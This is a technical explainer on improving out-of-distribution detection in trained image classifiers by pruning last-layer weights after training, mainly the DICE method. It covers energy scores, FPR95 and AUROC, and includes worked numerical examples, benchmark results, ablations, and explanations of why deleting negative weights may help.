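# Pruning trained classifiers after training to improve out-of-distribution detection, compared with retraining for sparsity

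## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and what pruning means

An image classifier assigns every picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier trained only on cats, dogs and horses will therefore assign a photograph of an airplane to one of those three classes, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from outside the distribution of the training data. In the work covered here, these inputs belong to none of the training classes. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) gives examples of OOD inputs, including a disease that a medical system has no class for, a new product in an online shop, and an unknown object in front of a self-driving car.

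Most detectors compute a score from the classifier's output and flag inputs with low scores. Pruning sets some of a network's weights, neurons or activations to zero. It sometimes makes the score more informative, and it needs no further training. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, pruned the last layer of trained classifiers and described their method as the first to use sparsification for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The main alternative is to train the network to be sparse or with a different architecture.

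### Why the wrong answers are confident

Training is part of the explanation, because the standard loss only rewards a network for telling the listed classes apart. Nothing in training penalises the network for confidently labelling an input that belongs to none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if it happens to share whatever features separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither.

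The softmax function, which converts a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities, makes the problem worse. It exponentiates each output and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". And because exponentials grow fast, a modest lead for one class becomes near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

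In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers makes the softmax probability of one class tend to 1. This holds in almost every direction, under a very mild condition on the weights. The theorem applies to networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its outputs are linear functions plus constants. Once the multiplier is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region, and the gaps between the outputs grow in proportion to the multiplier.

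Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images because pixel values are bounded. It is better read as a warning about the architecture than as an explanation of why a particular airplane is classified as a cat. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a provable remedy that adds a specially constructed class, but this requires changing the model.

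### From an image to a decision

Follow a photograph of a cat through a small classifier with three classes. The earlier layers reduce the image to a vector of activations, the penultimate features $h(x)$. Sun and Li worked with 342 of these in one network and 2,048 in another; here there are three. The last layer has a weight matrix $W$, with one column per class, and a bias vector $b$, and it produces one raw output, or logit, per class:

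$$f(x) = W^\top h(x) + b$$

Let the biases be zero and the other numbers be these:

| Unit | Activation on the cat photo | Weight to "cat" | Weight to "dog" | Weight to "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The cat logit is 4.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 6. Each term is a contribution, a weight multiplied by the activation it acts on. The dog and horse logits, calculated the same way, are 2 and 1.

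The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

For the cat photo the exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5, so the MSP is 403.4 / 413.5 = 0.976.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the logarithm of the denominator instead:

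$$S(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$$

They define energy as the negative of this quantity. We flip the sign here, so a higher energy score means "more likely ID". The cat photo scores log 413.5 = 6.02.

Suppose the same classifier receives a photo of an airplane that produces activations (2, 0, 1). The logits are 4, 0 and −1, each two lower than the cat photo's. Subtracting the same amount from every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so the MSP is 0.976 again, and no threshold on it can separate the two images. The energy score, however, drops to 4.02. A detector accepts an input as ID when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and flags it otherwise, so an energy threshold $\lambda$ of 5 would accept the cat and flag the airplane.

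Those numbers are contrived, but Liu and colleagues show a real pair that behaves almost the same way. A photograph from the classifier's own test data and a picture of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. This happens because the logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be high for ID images, so the subtraction removes much of the signal.

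The energy score also has a weakness, according to *TriScore* (2026), because some classes have high logits on all ID data, regardless of the evidence in the particular image. *TriScore* therefore subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Suppose a detector scores 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. Ten of the ID images score 9, nine score 6 and one scores 3. Four of the OOD images score 7 and six score 4.

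FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A threshold of 6 accepts 19 of the 20 ID images, or 95%. It also accepts four of the ten OOD images, the ones that score 7, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it doesn't require a threshold. This example has 200 pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. The ten ID images at 9 score higher in all 100 of their pairs. The nine at 6 score higher than only the six OOD images at 4, which adds 54 pairs, and the one at 3 scores higher than none. AUROC is therefore 154/200, or 77%, compared with 50% for chance.

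Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, which changes the meaning of FPR at 95%. Liu and colleagues and Sun and Li treat ID as positive, which gives the definition above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, treats OOD as positive, so its FPR at 95% is the share of ID images flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, catching at least 95% of ten OOD images means catching all ten, which requires flagging everything up to 7. That includes ten of the 20 ID images, so the FPR is 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer to compare across papers.

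### The test suites

Most of the results on pruning come from three groups of tests. The older tests pair a training set with a few unrelated image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K contains larger images in 1,000 classes.

| Suite | ID data | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, six sets | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Textures, SVHN, Places365, LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize, iSUN |
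| ImageNet, four sets | ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | Near: the other CIFAR set, Tiny ImageNet. Far: MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | ImageNet-1K | Near: SSB-hard, NINCO. Far: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Near-OOD sets are closer in content to the training classes than far-OOD sets are. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the ID data only in their classes, while far-OOD images also differ obviously in style or domain. This distinction works for CIFAR, but it is hard to say what counts as near for ImageNet's 1,000 diverse classes, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors performed on them.

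They also point out that most of the sets in earlier papers would count as far-OOD. They drop LSUN-Resize, which makes up one sixth of the older CIFAR average, because its images contain artifacts that make detection trivial. Version 1.5 also supplies separate OOD validation images for tuning, whose classes do not overlap with the test classes. In some earlier work, settings were chosen on the test data. This matters for pruning because pruning requires choosing a sparsity level, the fraction to set to zero.

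Whether energy outperforms MSP can depend on the benchmark suite. On the older suite of six CIFAR-10 sets, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% by replacing MSP with energy. On ImageNet-1K in version 1.5, energy raises far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 89.47%, but on the harder near-OOD cases AUROC falls slightly, from 76.02% to 75.89%.

None of these standard tests measures OOD generalisation, which is the ability to stay accurate when the images change but the classes do not. For example, a classifier should still label a blurry dog as a dog. *The Effects of Grouped Structural Global Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2025) studies pruning's effect on accuracy in new domains, not on OOD detection. Improving detection can make generalisation worse. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a large collection of outlier images. It got better at detecting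 most of the OOD sets, but its accuracy on shifted images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues include a "full-spectrum" test that counts corrupted and restyled images as ID, and they found it a significant challenge for every current approach.

### What pruning removes, and what for

In the small classifier above, weight pruning might delete the weight from unit 2 to "horse". The horse logit on the cat photo would then drop from 1 to −1, and the other logits would stay the same. The pruned layer multiplies $W$ element by element by a mask, an array of the same shape with a zero for each deleted weight and a one for each weight kept. Neuron pruning would instead delete unit 2 and all three of its weights. Both kinds of pruning are fixed in advance and apply to every input.

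Activation pruning chooses which units to drop separately for each input. A rule that keeps the two largest activations would drop unit 2 for the cat photo, but for an image with activations (1, 3, 2) it would drop unit 1. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, classifies this as "ephemeral" sparsification because each choice applies to only one example.

The toy example also illustrates why the choice of what to delete matters so much. With all three units in place, the cat's energy score exceeds the airplane's by 2. Deleting unit 2 increases this gap to about 2.5, while deleting unit 3 instead reduces it to about 1.

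Li and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They took a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from the class averages and restricted it to the most discriminating directions in feature space. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had used the OOD data to pick the directions, which a pruning rule cannot do, and in one vision transformer the directions that suited one OOD set made detection worse on others. Pruning the last layer, or the activations that enter it, is also limited because it can only reweight what the features already contain. On the harder OOD sets, even a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD features could not fully separate them.

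Most pruning research aims to make networks smaller or faster while keeping about the same accuracy on ordinary test data, rather than to improve out-of-distribution detection. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, count more than three thousand pruning papers from 2020 to 2024 and give acceleration as the primary objective. Removing whole neurons leaves a smaller dense network that runs faster on any hardware, whereas removing scattered weights speeds up the network only with special hardware or software.

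For OOD detection, the pruned layer only has to produce the score, so it does not need to classify well. Sun and Li compute the score with the pruned weights, then classify accepted images with the original last layer, so pruning does not change accuracy on those images. The model does not get smaller, because it still needs the full layer.

The terms "post-training" and "post hoc" are easy to confuse. In compression work, "post-training pruning" normally includes a round of retraining to repair the damage from pruning, and *SPRUNN* (2026) still describes it that way. A post hoc method in OOD detection involves no retraining.

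### Three ways to get a sparser detector

Pruning a finished classifier takes the least setup. The trained weights keep their values, and a rule determines which weights or activations to zero out when computing the score. Some of these methods still need data, even though they need no training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) class DICE as an inference-time method with a calibration component, since it needs average activations over ID images. They list ASH, which prunes activations, as purely inference-time.

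Another option is to freeze the trained weights and train only a mask or a small added part. This requires some optimisation but leaves the original classifier unchanged. The idea has a precedent in continual learning, where a model learns new tasks one after another. Gupta and colleagues cite PiggyBack, which learns a separate binary mask for each task over one shared network.

Retraining changes the weights. A network can lose connections gradually as it trains, or start out sparse and swap connections during training, and *Sparsity in Deep Learning* covers many schedules of both kinds. Changing the architecture also counts as retraining. Retraining takes the most computation of the three approaches, though computation is only part of a production team's costs. It can alter the features from the first layer up, which a mask on the last layer cannot do. It also produces a new classifier,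 so someone has to recheck accuracy on the original task.

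## Keeping only the weights that contribute most to each class

DICE (Directed Sparsification) changes only the weight matrix between a trained classifier's penultimate features and its logits. It keeps the weights that usually add most to a class's logit, sets the rest to zero, and computes the energy score from the resulting logits. The sparsification is "directed" because it selects weights by ranking them rather than at random. Sun and Li based the method on the observation that an ID image's logit for a class depends mostly on a few units, whereas an OOD image's logit also includes noise from many others.

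### Building the mask

The weights are ranked by their contributions. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) defines a parameter's contribution to a logit as the logit's value with the parameter in place minus its value with the parameter set to zero. For the last-layer weight from unit $i$ to class $c$, this difference is the product of the weight and the activation, $W_{ic}h_i(x)$.

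Contributions vary from image to image, but DICE uses one fixed mask for all of them. It therefore averages over the training data:

$$V_{ic} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[W_{ic}\,h_i(x)\right] = W_{ic}\,\bar{h}_i$$

Here $\bar{h}_i$ is the average activation of unit $i$. The second equality holds because the weight is the same for every image. It makes the contribution matrix $V$ quick to compute: one pass over the training images gives the vector of average activations, and multiplying each column of $W$ elementwise by that vector gives $V$. The average is over images of all classes, so this step doesn't need labels.

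The rest of the method is short:

1. Rank all the entries of $V$ in one list, across every unit and every class.
2. Build a mask $M$ with ones at the positions of the $k$ largest entries and zeros everywhere else.
3. For a new image, compute the logits with the masked weights, $f^{\mathrm{DICE}}(x) = (M \odot W)^\top h(x) + b$, where $\odot$ multiplies element by element.
4. Compute the energy score of these logits and flag the image if the score falls below the threshold.
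5. If the image passes, classify it with the original $W$, which keeps accuracy on accepted images unchanged.

If the last layer has $m$ input features and $C$ classes, keeping $k$ of its weights gives a sparsity level of $p = 1 - k/(mC)$. For ImageNet, Sun and Li used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 input features to the last layer and 1,000 classes, so that layer has 2,048,000 weights. A sparsity level of 70% keeps 614,400 of them. The biases are unchanged.

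The method takes very little code, and Sun and Li build the mask in three lines. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.dice*, from the open-source OOD detection library pytorch-ood, computes the average activations and flattens the contribution matrix to find one threshold. It then zeroes every weight whose contribution does not exceed that threshold, adds the biases and computes the energy score.

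All classes share a single threshold, so they can keep different numbers of weights. A class whose weights are small, or come from rarely active units, can lose nearly all of them while another class keeps most of its own.

The ranking also depends on sign. In a network like ResNet-50, the penultimate features come from ReLU units and are never negative, so a contribution can be negative only if its weight is. Negative weights therefore never rank above positive ones. DICE deletes negative weights before any positive ones, starting with those that usually lower a logit the most.

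### A small example

The table describes an invented classifier with four units, two classes (A and B), and no biases. It lists each unit's average activation over the training images and the contributions calculated from it.

| Unit | Average activation | Weight to A | Weight to B | Contribution to A | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
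| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

At a sparsity level of 50%, DICE keeps four of the eight weights. The four largest contributions are 2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Keeping only their weights removes all four negative weights and leaves (1, 0, 0.5, 0) for A and (0, 1.2, 0, 0.4) for B.

An ID image with features (2.2, 0.3, 1.1, 0.8) is close to the training average. An OOD image with features (2.2, 0, 0, 0.1) activates unit 1 just as strongly but almost nothing else. The table shows how the mask affects both images and a second OOD image with features (1, 2, 0.5, 1).

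| Input | Logits (A, B), all weights | Energy score | Logits (A, B), masked | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 2.27, −0.64 | 2.32 | 2.75, 0.68 | 2.87 |
| First OOD image | 2.17, −1.06 | 2.21 | 2.20, 0.04 | 2.31 |
| Second OOD image | −0.65, 2.20 | 2.26 | 1.25, 2.80 | 2.99 |

With all the weights, the ID image scores only 0.11 higher than the first OOD image. Masking widens the gap to 0.56. On the ID image, unit 3 adds 0.55 to A's logit, while units 2 and 4 subtract 0.48. The mask keeps unit 3's contribution and removes the other two. The first OOD image has almost no activity in these three units, so its score barely changes.

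Masking has the opposite effect on the second OOD image. Its score goes from 0.07 below the ID image's to 0.12 above it, so a detector that could have separated the two would now rank them in the wrong order. Unit 2 is four times as active on this image as it is on average, and the mask deletes its weight of −0.8, which had lowered the logit for A. DICE builds its mask from ID averages alone, so it doesn't guarantee that OOD inputs will behave like the first image rather than the second, and only experiments can show whether they do.

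### The results from 2022

For the ImageNet tests, Sun and Li took PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50, estimated the average activations from the entire training set, and deleted 70% of the last-layer weights. The four OOD sets are samples of 10,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and all of Textures. Sun and Li removed concepts that overlap with ImageNet's classes. The table gives FPR95 in percent. ReAct is a related post hoc method that caps unusually high activations.

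| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.99 | 70.83 | 73.99 | 68.00 | 66.95 |
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| DICE | 25.63 | 35.15 | 46.49 | 31.72 | 34.75 |
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| DICE + ReAct | 18.64 | 25.45 | 36.86 | 28.07 | 27.25 |

The energy and DICE rows use the same network, features and scoring function, and differ only in the mask. The mask lowers the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 34.75% and raises the average AUROC from 86.17% to 90.77%. On iNaturalist, it reduces the number of OOD images the detector accepts from about 5,570 of 10,000 to about 2,560.

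ReAct alone did better on average than DICE alone, and combining them gave the best average FPR95, 27.25%. Sun reports that adding the mask to ReAct gained 5.78 points, but the averages in the table differ by 4.18. FPR95 fell by 19 points on Textures, where ReAct was weak, which more than accounts for the average improvement. On SUN and Places, the combination was slightly worse than ReAct alone, so these results give no reason to add the mask when OOD inputs look like street scenes and landscapes.

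Sun and Li trained a DenseNet-101, which has 342 penultimate features, on each CIFAR dataset, then deleted 90% of the last-layer weights. Average FPR95 on the six OOD sets fell from 68.45% to 49.72% with CIFAR-100 as ID data, and from 26.55% to 20.83% with CIFAR-10. The DICE averages come from five runs, with standard deviations of 1.69 points for CIFAR-100 and 1.58 for CIFAR-10, so the improvements are about 11 and 3.6 standard deviations.

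The effect again varied widely between sets. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 dropped from 87.46% to 54.65% for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, but hardly changed for Places365 (79.20% to 79.58%). On CIFAR-10, the mask raised FPR95 for Places365 from 39.40% to 48.59% and lowered it for the other five sets. Such mixed effects are what one would expect from the small example. Without LSUN-Resize, the set with the telltale artifacts, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 would still fall, from 68.0% to 49.8%.

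Published figures for DICE on these six sets also vary. *DAVIS* (2026), which introduces a newer post hoc method, lists DICE at 14.51% on CIFAR-10 and 44.91% on CIFAR-100. Both are several points better than the original results and outside the run-to-run variation, so something in the set-up must affect the results. In the leaderboard figures that Xu and Yang reproduce, DICE performs worse than the plain energy score on the later OpenOOD tests for CIFAR-10.

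The mask helped most on ImageNet, where it reduced FPR95 by about 40% in relative terms, compared with 27% on CIFAR-100 and 22% on CIFAR-10. Sun suggests this may be because a larger feature space carries more noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two CIFAR networks have the same number of features and DICE still helped more on CIFAR-100.

Scores other than energy can also be computed from the masked logits. When Sun and Li applied the mask before computing MSP on CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell from 48.73% to 43.67%. This is nearly as large a drop in percentage points as the mask produced for energy, but MSP with the mask still performs far worse than energy without pruning.

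Sun and Li compared DICE with one method that requires retraining, Generalized ODIN, which uses a specialised network and a different loss. They trained it for 200 epochs on CIFAR, twice as long as the ordinary network. Its average FPR95 was 34.25% on CIFAR-10, 52.87% on CIFAR-100 and 66.07% on ImageNet, worse than DICE on all three. So masking the weights of a trained classifier can beat at least one method that trains a network specifically for out-of-distribution detection. However, Generalized ODIN does not train for sparsity, and Sun and Li left out sparse training and sparser architectures because, they said, retraining can be prohibitively expensive in production. Their experiments therefore don't show whether a network trained to be sparse would have done better.

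### Which weights to delete

Sun and Li tested whether removing weights helps regardless of which ones are removed. They deleted the same fraction of weights (70% on ImageNet) under several rules and used the energy score each time.

| What the rule deletes | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.41 | 86.17 | 26.55 | 68.45 |
| Random weights | 76.28 | 76.55 | 62.12 | 77.48 |
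| Random neurons | 83.91 | 64.98 | 86.63 | 85.56 |
| Smallest weights | 52.81 | 87.08 | 24.25 | 59.93 |
| Weakest neurons | 90.80 | 49.15 | 26.55 | 68.48 |
| Lowest contributions (DICE) | 34.75 | 90.77 | 20.83 | 49.72 |

Deleting weights at random made detection worse on all three datasets. At the same sparsity, DICE and random deletion are more than 41 points apart on ImageNet, so sparsity alone does not explain DICE's improvement.

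On ImageNet, deleting the neurons whose outgoing weights had the smallest overall size removed about 1,430 of the 2,048 units for every class at once and lowered AUROC to 49.15%, which is no better than guessing. The same method had almost no effect on CIFAR, most likely because many units in those networks already had almost no influence on the logits, and these were the ones removed. The ImageNet result suggests that the overall size of a unit's outgoing weights is a poor guide to whether the unit matters when the network has a thousand classes to distinguish.

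Magnitude pruning, the standard approach in compression work, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It helped on all three datasets, but its improvement on ImageNet was only about a quarter of DICE's. Unlike DICE, it can keep a large negative weight, and it ignores how active a unit usually is. In the small example, it would rank the weight of −0.8 from unit 2 to class A third of eight, while DICE ranks it seventh. Sun and Li attribute the smaller improvement to the negative weights, which they think let noise into the logits.

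Another test, which kept a mixture of the highest and lowest contributions instead of only the highest, probably doesn't isolate the effect of sign. Its FPR95 was 24.25% on CIFAR-10 and 59.93% on CIFAR-100, clearly worse than DICE, but the paper's supplement gives exactly the same averages for magnitude pruning. The two are probably the same experiment under different names. If so, these results don't show how much of DICE's advantage comes from the sign of the weights and how much from the average activations.

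When DICE's rule was reversed to keep only the weights that contribute least, the detector wrongly accepted 91.87% of OOD images on CIFAR-10 and 99.70% on CIFAR-100.

### How many weights to delete

Sun and Li also varied the sparsity level. The accuracy columns show how well the masked layer would classify ID images if used for that.

| Last-layer weights deleted | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
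|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.41 | 75.20 | 26.55 | 94.50 |
| 10% | 40.25 | 73.38 | 21.92 | 94.33 |
| 30% | 34.70 | 73.57 | 21.75 | 94.35 |
| 50% | 34.58 | 73.80 | 21.76 | 94.35 |
| 70% | 34.75 | 73.82 | 21.76 | 94.35 |
| 90% | 40.10 | 73.36 | 21.76 | 94.38 |
| 99% | 75.79 | 63.28 | 57.57 | 60.81 |

Deleting the lowest-ranked 10% of weights lowers ImageNet's FPR95 to 40.25%, which is three quarters of the improvement from deleting 70%, even though the layer is still hardly sparse. Given how the ranking treats sign, those first 10% are almost certainly the weights with the most strongly negative contributions. Most of DICE's gain on ImageNet therefore seems to come from removing a minority of harmful weights, and rather little from concentrating the score on a few weights.

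After that the curve is nearly flat. ImageNet's FPR95 changes by less than 0.2 points between 30% and 70%, and CIFAR-10's changes by 0.01 between 30% and 90%. The weights in the middle of the ranking must contribute so little on both ID and OOD images that removing them has almost no effect.

Deleting 99% of the weights makes detection worse on ImageNet, raising FPR95 from 58.41% with the unpruned layer to 75.79%. Only 20,480 weights remain, about 20 per class on average, and some classes may keep far fewer because all classes share one threshold. On CIFAR-10, only about 34 weights remain for all ten classes.

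The original layer is worth keeping because masking lowers classification accuracy. At 70% sparsity, the masked layer would classify 73.82% of ImageNet's test images correctly, down from 75.20%. Even the 10% mask would lower accuracy by 1.82 points. The weights that hurt OOD detection also help somewhat with classification, which makes sense because a negative weight helps rule out a class that resembles the right one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops by less than 0.2 points at every sparsity level up to 90%.

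In practice, users have to choose a sparsity level without seeing the OOD inputs. Sun and Li generated images of Gaussian noise, drawing each pixel value independently, and chose whichever of six levels best separated these images from ID images. This procedure selected 90% for both CIFAR datasets and 70% for ImageNet. On ImageNet, the selected level was only 0.17 points worse than the best level, 50%, but three of the six levels would have done about as well.

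*OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for OOD detection in medical images, searched levels between 60% and 95% for DICE and chose 65%, 80%, 85% and 95% in four different settings. This spread could mean that the best level depends heavily on the data, or that the curves were flat there too and small chance differences decided which level scored highest.

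## Why deleting weights might separate the scores

A detector separates ID from OOD images well when the gap between their average scores is large relative to the spread of the scores. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a gap of one standard deviation would give an AUROC of 76% and an FPR95 of 74%. A gap of two would give 92% and 36%. Deleting weights could help by narrowing the spread or by widening the gap. Researchers have proposed explanations of both kinds, but none accounts for all the experimental results.

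### Less noise in the sum

Sun and Li explain DICE mainly through the spread. Apart from the bias, the logit for a class is a sum of contributions $v_i = W_{ic}h_i(x)$, one from each of the $m$ units. Across OOD images, each contribution varies with some variance $\sigma_i^2$. Number the units from the lowest average ID contribution to the highest, and delete the first $t$. If the contributions are independent, their variances add up, so deletion removes exactly the variance of the deleted terms:

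$$\mathrm{Var}[f_c] - \mathrm{Var}[f_c^{\mathrm{DICE}}] = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i^2$$

Units in a real network are not independent. The general version adds covariances:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{1\le i<j\le m}\mathrm{Cov}(v_i,v_j) - 2\sum_{t<i<j\le m}\mathrm{Cov}(v_i,v_j)$$

This quantity can be negative. Suppose two units always activate equally and have weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, and deleting the negative weight adds variance to the logit. Whether deletion reduces the variance is therefore an empirical question.

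Sun and Li measured it for the "airplane" logit of their CIFAR-10 network, using SVHN as OOD data. The first two terms came to 6.8 and the last to 2.2, so the variance fell by 4.6. The total variance before deletion was at least 6.8, so the mask removed at most about two thirds of it. That is still a large reduction, though it comes from one class and one OOD set.

Less noise in each logit can also lower the average OOD score, because the energy score is close to the largest logit, and the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be high. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the largest logit is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 logits, 2.5 for 100, and 3.2 for 1,000. This might partly explain why DICE helped most on ImageNet. However, real logits share the same activations, so their noise is not independent.

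A more basic problem is that the lemma applies to any set of deleted terms. Keeping only the weights with the lowest contributions also drops most of the terms from the sum and, under independence, reduces the variance. Yet this gave an FPR95 of 91.87% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.55% for the unpruned layer. Deleting every weight would reduce the variance to zero but leave no signal for detection. The lemma also doesn't explain why DICE made detection worse on Places365 with the same CIFAR-10 network, since the deleted terms have variance there too.

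DICE can produce a small version of this extreme case. It uses one threshold for all classes, so it can delete every weight of a class, as *Comprehensive OOD Detection Improvements* (2024) points out. That class's logit is then a constant, with no variance and no information about the image.

What matters is how much of the gap a deleted term takes with it. Assume independent terms with the same variances on ID and OOD images. If a term supplies a share $a$ of the gap in means and a share $b$ of the variance, deleting it multiplies the ratio of gap to standard deviation by

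$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-b}}$$

For small shares, this exceeds 1 when $a$ is less than about half of $b$. Deleting a term with 5% of the gap and 20% of the variance raises the ratio by 6%, while deleting one with 15% of the gap and 20% of the variance lowers it by 5%. DICE can't calculate $a$ because it depends on the OOD data, so it uses the average ID contribution instead.

Sun and Li also measured the gap itself, as the difference between the average largest logit on ID images and on OOD images. These are the results for CIFAR-100, averaged over the six OOD sets:

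| Last-layer weights deleted | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean output | 6.67 | 7.36 | 8.04 | 7.99 | 7.28 | 7.92 |

Pruning widened the gap at every sparsity level, by 9% to 21%. A rough calculation suggests that this contributed more to the improvement in detection than any reduction in variance. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same variance, the rise in AUROC from 81.19% to 87.23% at 90% sparsity would require the ratio of gap to standard deviation to grow by 28%. The gap grew by 19%, so the standard deviation would only have had to shrink by about 8%. The calculation is approximate because real scores aren't exactly normal and the averages hide differences between OOD sets.

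Sun and Li also plot the standard deviation of the OOD energy scores divided by the average ID score at each sparsity level. This ratio falls as sparsity rises. However, if the mask raises ID scores, the ratio can fall even when the OOD scores are as spread out as before.

### What the negative weights do

DICE probably raises the scores, because it deletes negative weights first, and after a ReLU these can only lower a logit. Many weights should be negative. The gradient of the standard softmax loss with respect to one unit's weights sums to zero across the classes, so the loss never changes the sum of those weights. Weight decay, a common training penalty that shrinks all weights, pulls that sum towards zero. A unit with large positive weights to some classes must then have negative weights to others.

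If about half of the weights are negative, every ImageNet mask up to 50% sparsity deletes only negative weights. DICE reached its lowest FPR95 on ImageNet at 50% sparsity, so deleting negative weights could account for the entire improvement. Deleting just the first 10% of weights gave about three quarters of that improvement on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, deleting the first 10% gave 97% of the improvement seen at 90% sparsity.

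Xu and Yang (2024), in *ITP*, found a similar pattern when they ranked weights slightly differently, by each weight's average contribution over training images of its own class. On ImageNet, deleting the lowest 10% gave an FPR95 of 35.90%, compared with 58.41% for the plain energy score. The best sparsity level in the same series gave 33.00%, so deleting the lowest 10% achieved nearly nine tenths of the largest improvement. Their runs also deleted any contribution more than five standard deviations above its average, which probably accounts for a small part of the result.

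A weight's sign alone can't fully explain DICE's gain, since DICE ranks the negative weights by how much they usually subtract. The direct test would be to delete all the negative weights and no others, then compare the result with DICE at the same sparsity, but Sun and Li didn't run it. The closest evidence comes from magnitude pruning, which keeps large negative weights and achieved only about a quarter of DICE's gain on ImageNet.

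A comparison with vision transformers, whose final features don't come from a ReLU, supports the same conclusion. *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that DICE lowered the FPR95 of the transformer ViT-B/16 on the four ImageNet sets from 32.09% to 28.40%. This is a relative reduction of 11%, compared with 40% for ResNet-50. The two networks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

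It's less obvious why deleting negative weights should help, because negative contributions also lower the scores of OOD images, which is what a detector needs. One possible reason is a weakness of the energy score that *FEVER OOD* (2025) describes. An ID image and an OOD image can have different features but the same energy score when the difference between their feature vectors lies in the null space of the last layer, the set of feature changes that leave every logit the same.

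For example, suppose there is a single class and two units with weights 1 and −1. An ID image with activations (3, 2) and an OOD image with activations (1, 0) both get a logit of 1, because the ID image's stronger activations of the two units cancel out. Without the negative weight, the logits are 3 and 1.

If ID images generally produce stronger activations, deleting negative weights would let more of that difference reach the score, which fits the wider gap that Sun and Li measured. But ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and only 1,000 ImageNet classes, so at least 1,048 dimensions of feature differences can't affect the logits, with or without a mask. The mask only changes which differences are lost, and it could just as well hide a useful one.

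### Whether unimportant weights add more to OOD logits

Chen and colleagues, like Xu and Yang, argue instead that weights which matter little on ID images contribute more on OOD images. Deleting them would then lower the OOD logits more than the ID logits, widening the gap.

Chen and colleagues choose which weights to delete based on sensitivity, the average size of the gradient of the energy score with respect to a weight. For a last-layer weight from unit $i$ to class $c$, the gradient is $p_c(x)h_i(x)$, where $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$ and $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. The weight therefore has low sensitivity if unit $i$ is rarely active when class $c$ has a high probability. The weight's value affects its sensitivity only through $p_c$.

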